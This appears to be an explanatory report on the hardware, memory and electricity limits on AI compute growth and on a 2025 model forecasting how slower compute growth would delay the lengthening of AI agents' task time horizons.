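Companies can only buy as much AI hardware as suppliers can make and connect. In 2025 the supply of AI chips depended mainly on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and on advanced packaging, which joins the two into one unit. Epoch AI found that factories could have made more of the processors themselves. Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by the spring of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

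When memory prices rise, part of any increase in spending buys no extra compute. But component shortages can ease quickly when suppliers expand. The compute in the TPU chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Electricity supply takes longer to expand. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about 38 billion dollars to build and equip, which means a trillion dollars buys roughly 26 gigawatts. After three more years of 70% growth, one year's spending would buy about 130 gigawatts at the same price, more than a quarter of the average power that the United States uses. No country, except perhaps China, has added generating capacity and grid connections for one industry nearly that fast.

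Sites that already have a large power connection and building permits are scarce. Anthropic's partners are using five sites from several developers, partly because no single company could prepare that many quickly. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late, although its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply.

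Public opposition could make the delays worse. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028, Reuters reports. Companies could build some of it in other countries instead, but they would usually need to obtain new permits and a new power supply.

### What slower growth would do to progress

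Compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the amount of compute added each year has been growing 2.2-fold annually, and spending then stays flat while chips still improve by 30% a year. If no chips wear out, the world's total compute grows by about 71% in the first year, 54% in the second and 46% in the third. Its growth rate then gradually falls toward 30% a year.

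*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much such a change would slow progress. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. In this model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, so a compute slowdown reduces progress through both smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

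The model implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves (on a logarithmic scale), so does the growth of time horizons. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, with horizons doubling about every seven months. The table applies the model's relation to slower compute growth and shows how long agents would take to get from a 16-hour horizon to a working month of 167 hours.

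| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time from 16 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold, the past trend | 7 months | 2 years |
| 2.2-fold, spending up 70% a year | 10.5 months | 3 years |
| 1.3-fold, flat spending in the long run | 32 months | 9 years |

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that agents that complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown. For agents that succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

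A test of the model compared larger and smaller versions of two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family the algorithms are the same, so only compute differs. Horizons rose with compute at a fairly steady rate, with some levelling off among the largest models. If that levelling off is real, the delays are longer. Agents that can do a week's work would be delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast. Two families are too few to settle which forecast is right.

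The model's most doubtful assumption is that research staff don't affect algorithmic progress. Including human researchers in the model changes the result little, since halving compute growth would still cut the growth of horizons by about 45%. But the model also excludes AI systems that do research well enough to speed up software progress on a fixed stock of chips, which is the main way progress could outpace spending.

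More recent results fit the model less well. The model starts from the observation that horizons had grown at a constant rate since 2019, but METR's later data show them doubling about every 130 days since 2023. That is roughly sevenfold growth a year, while OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year. Something besides the amount of compute, such as reinforcement learning or better data, seems to have added to the recent gains. If those gains continue without more compute, a slowdown in spending would reduce progress less than Whitfill and colleagues expect. If they also depended on the rapid growth of compute, for example because reinforcement learning needs ever more of it, a slowdown would cut short a faster trend, so each lost year would matter more.
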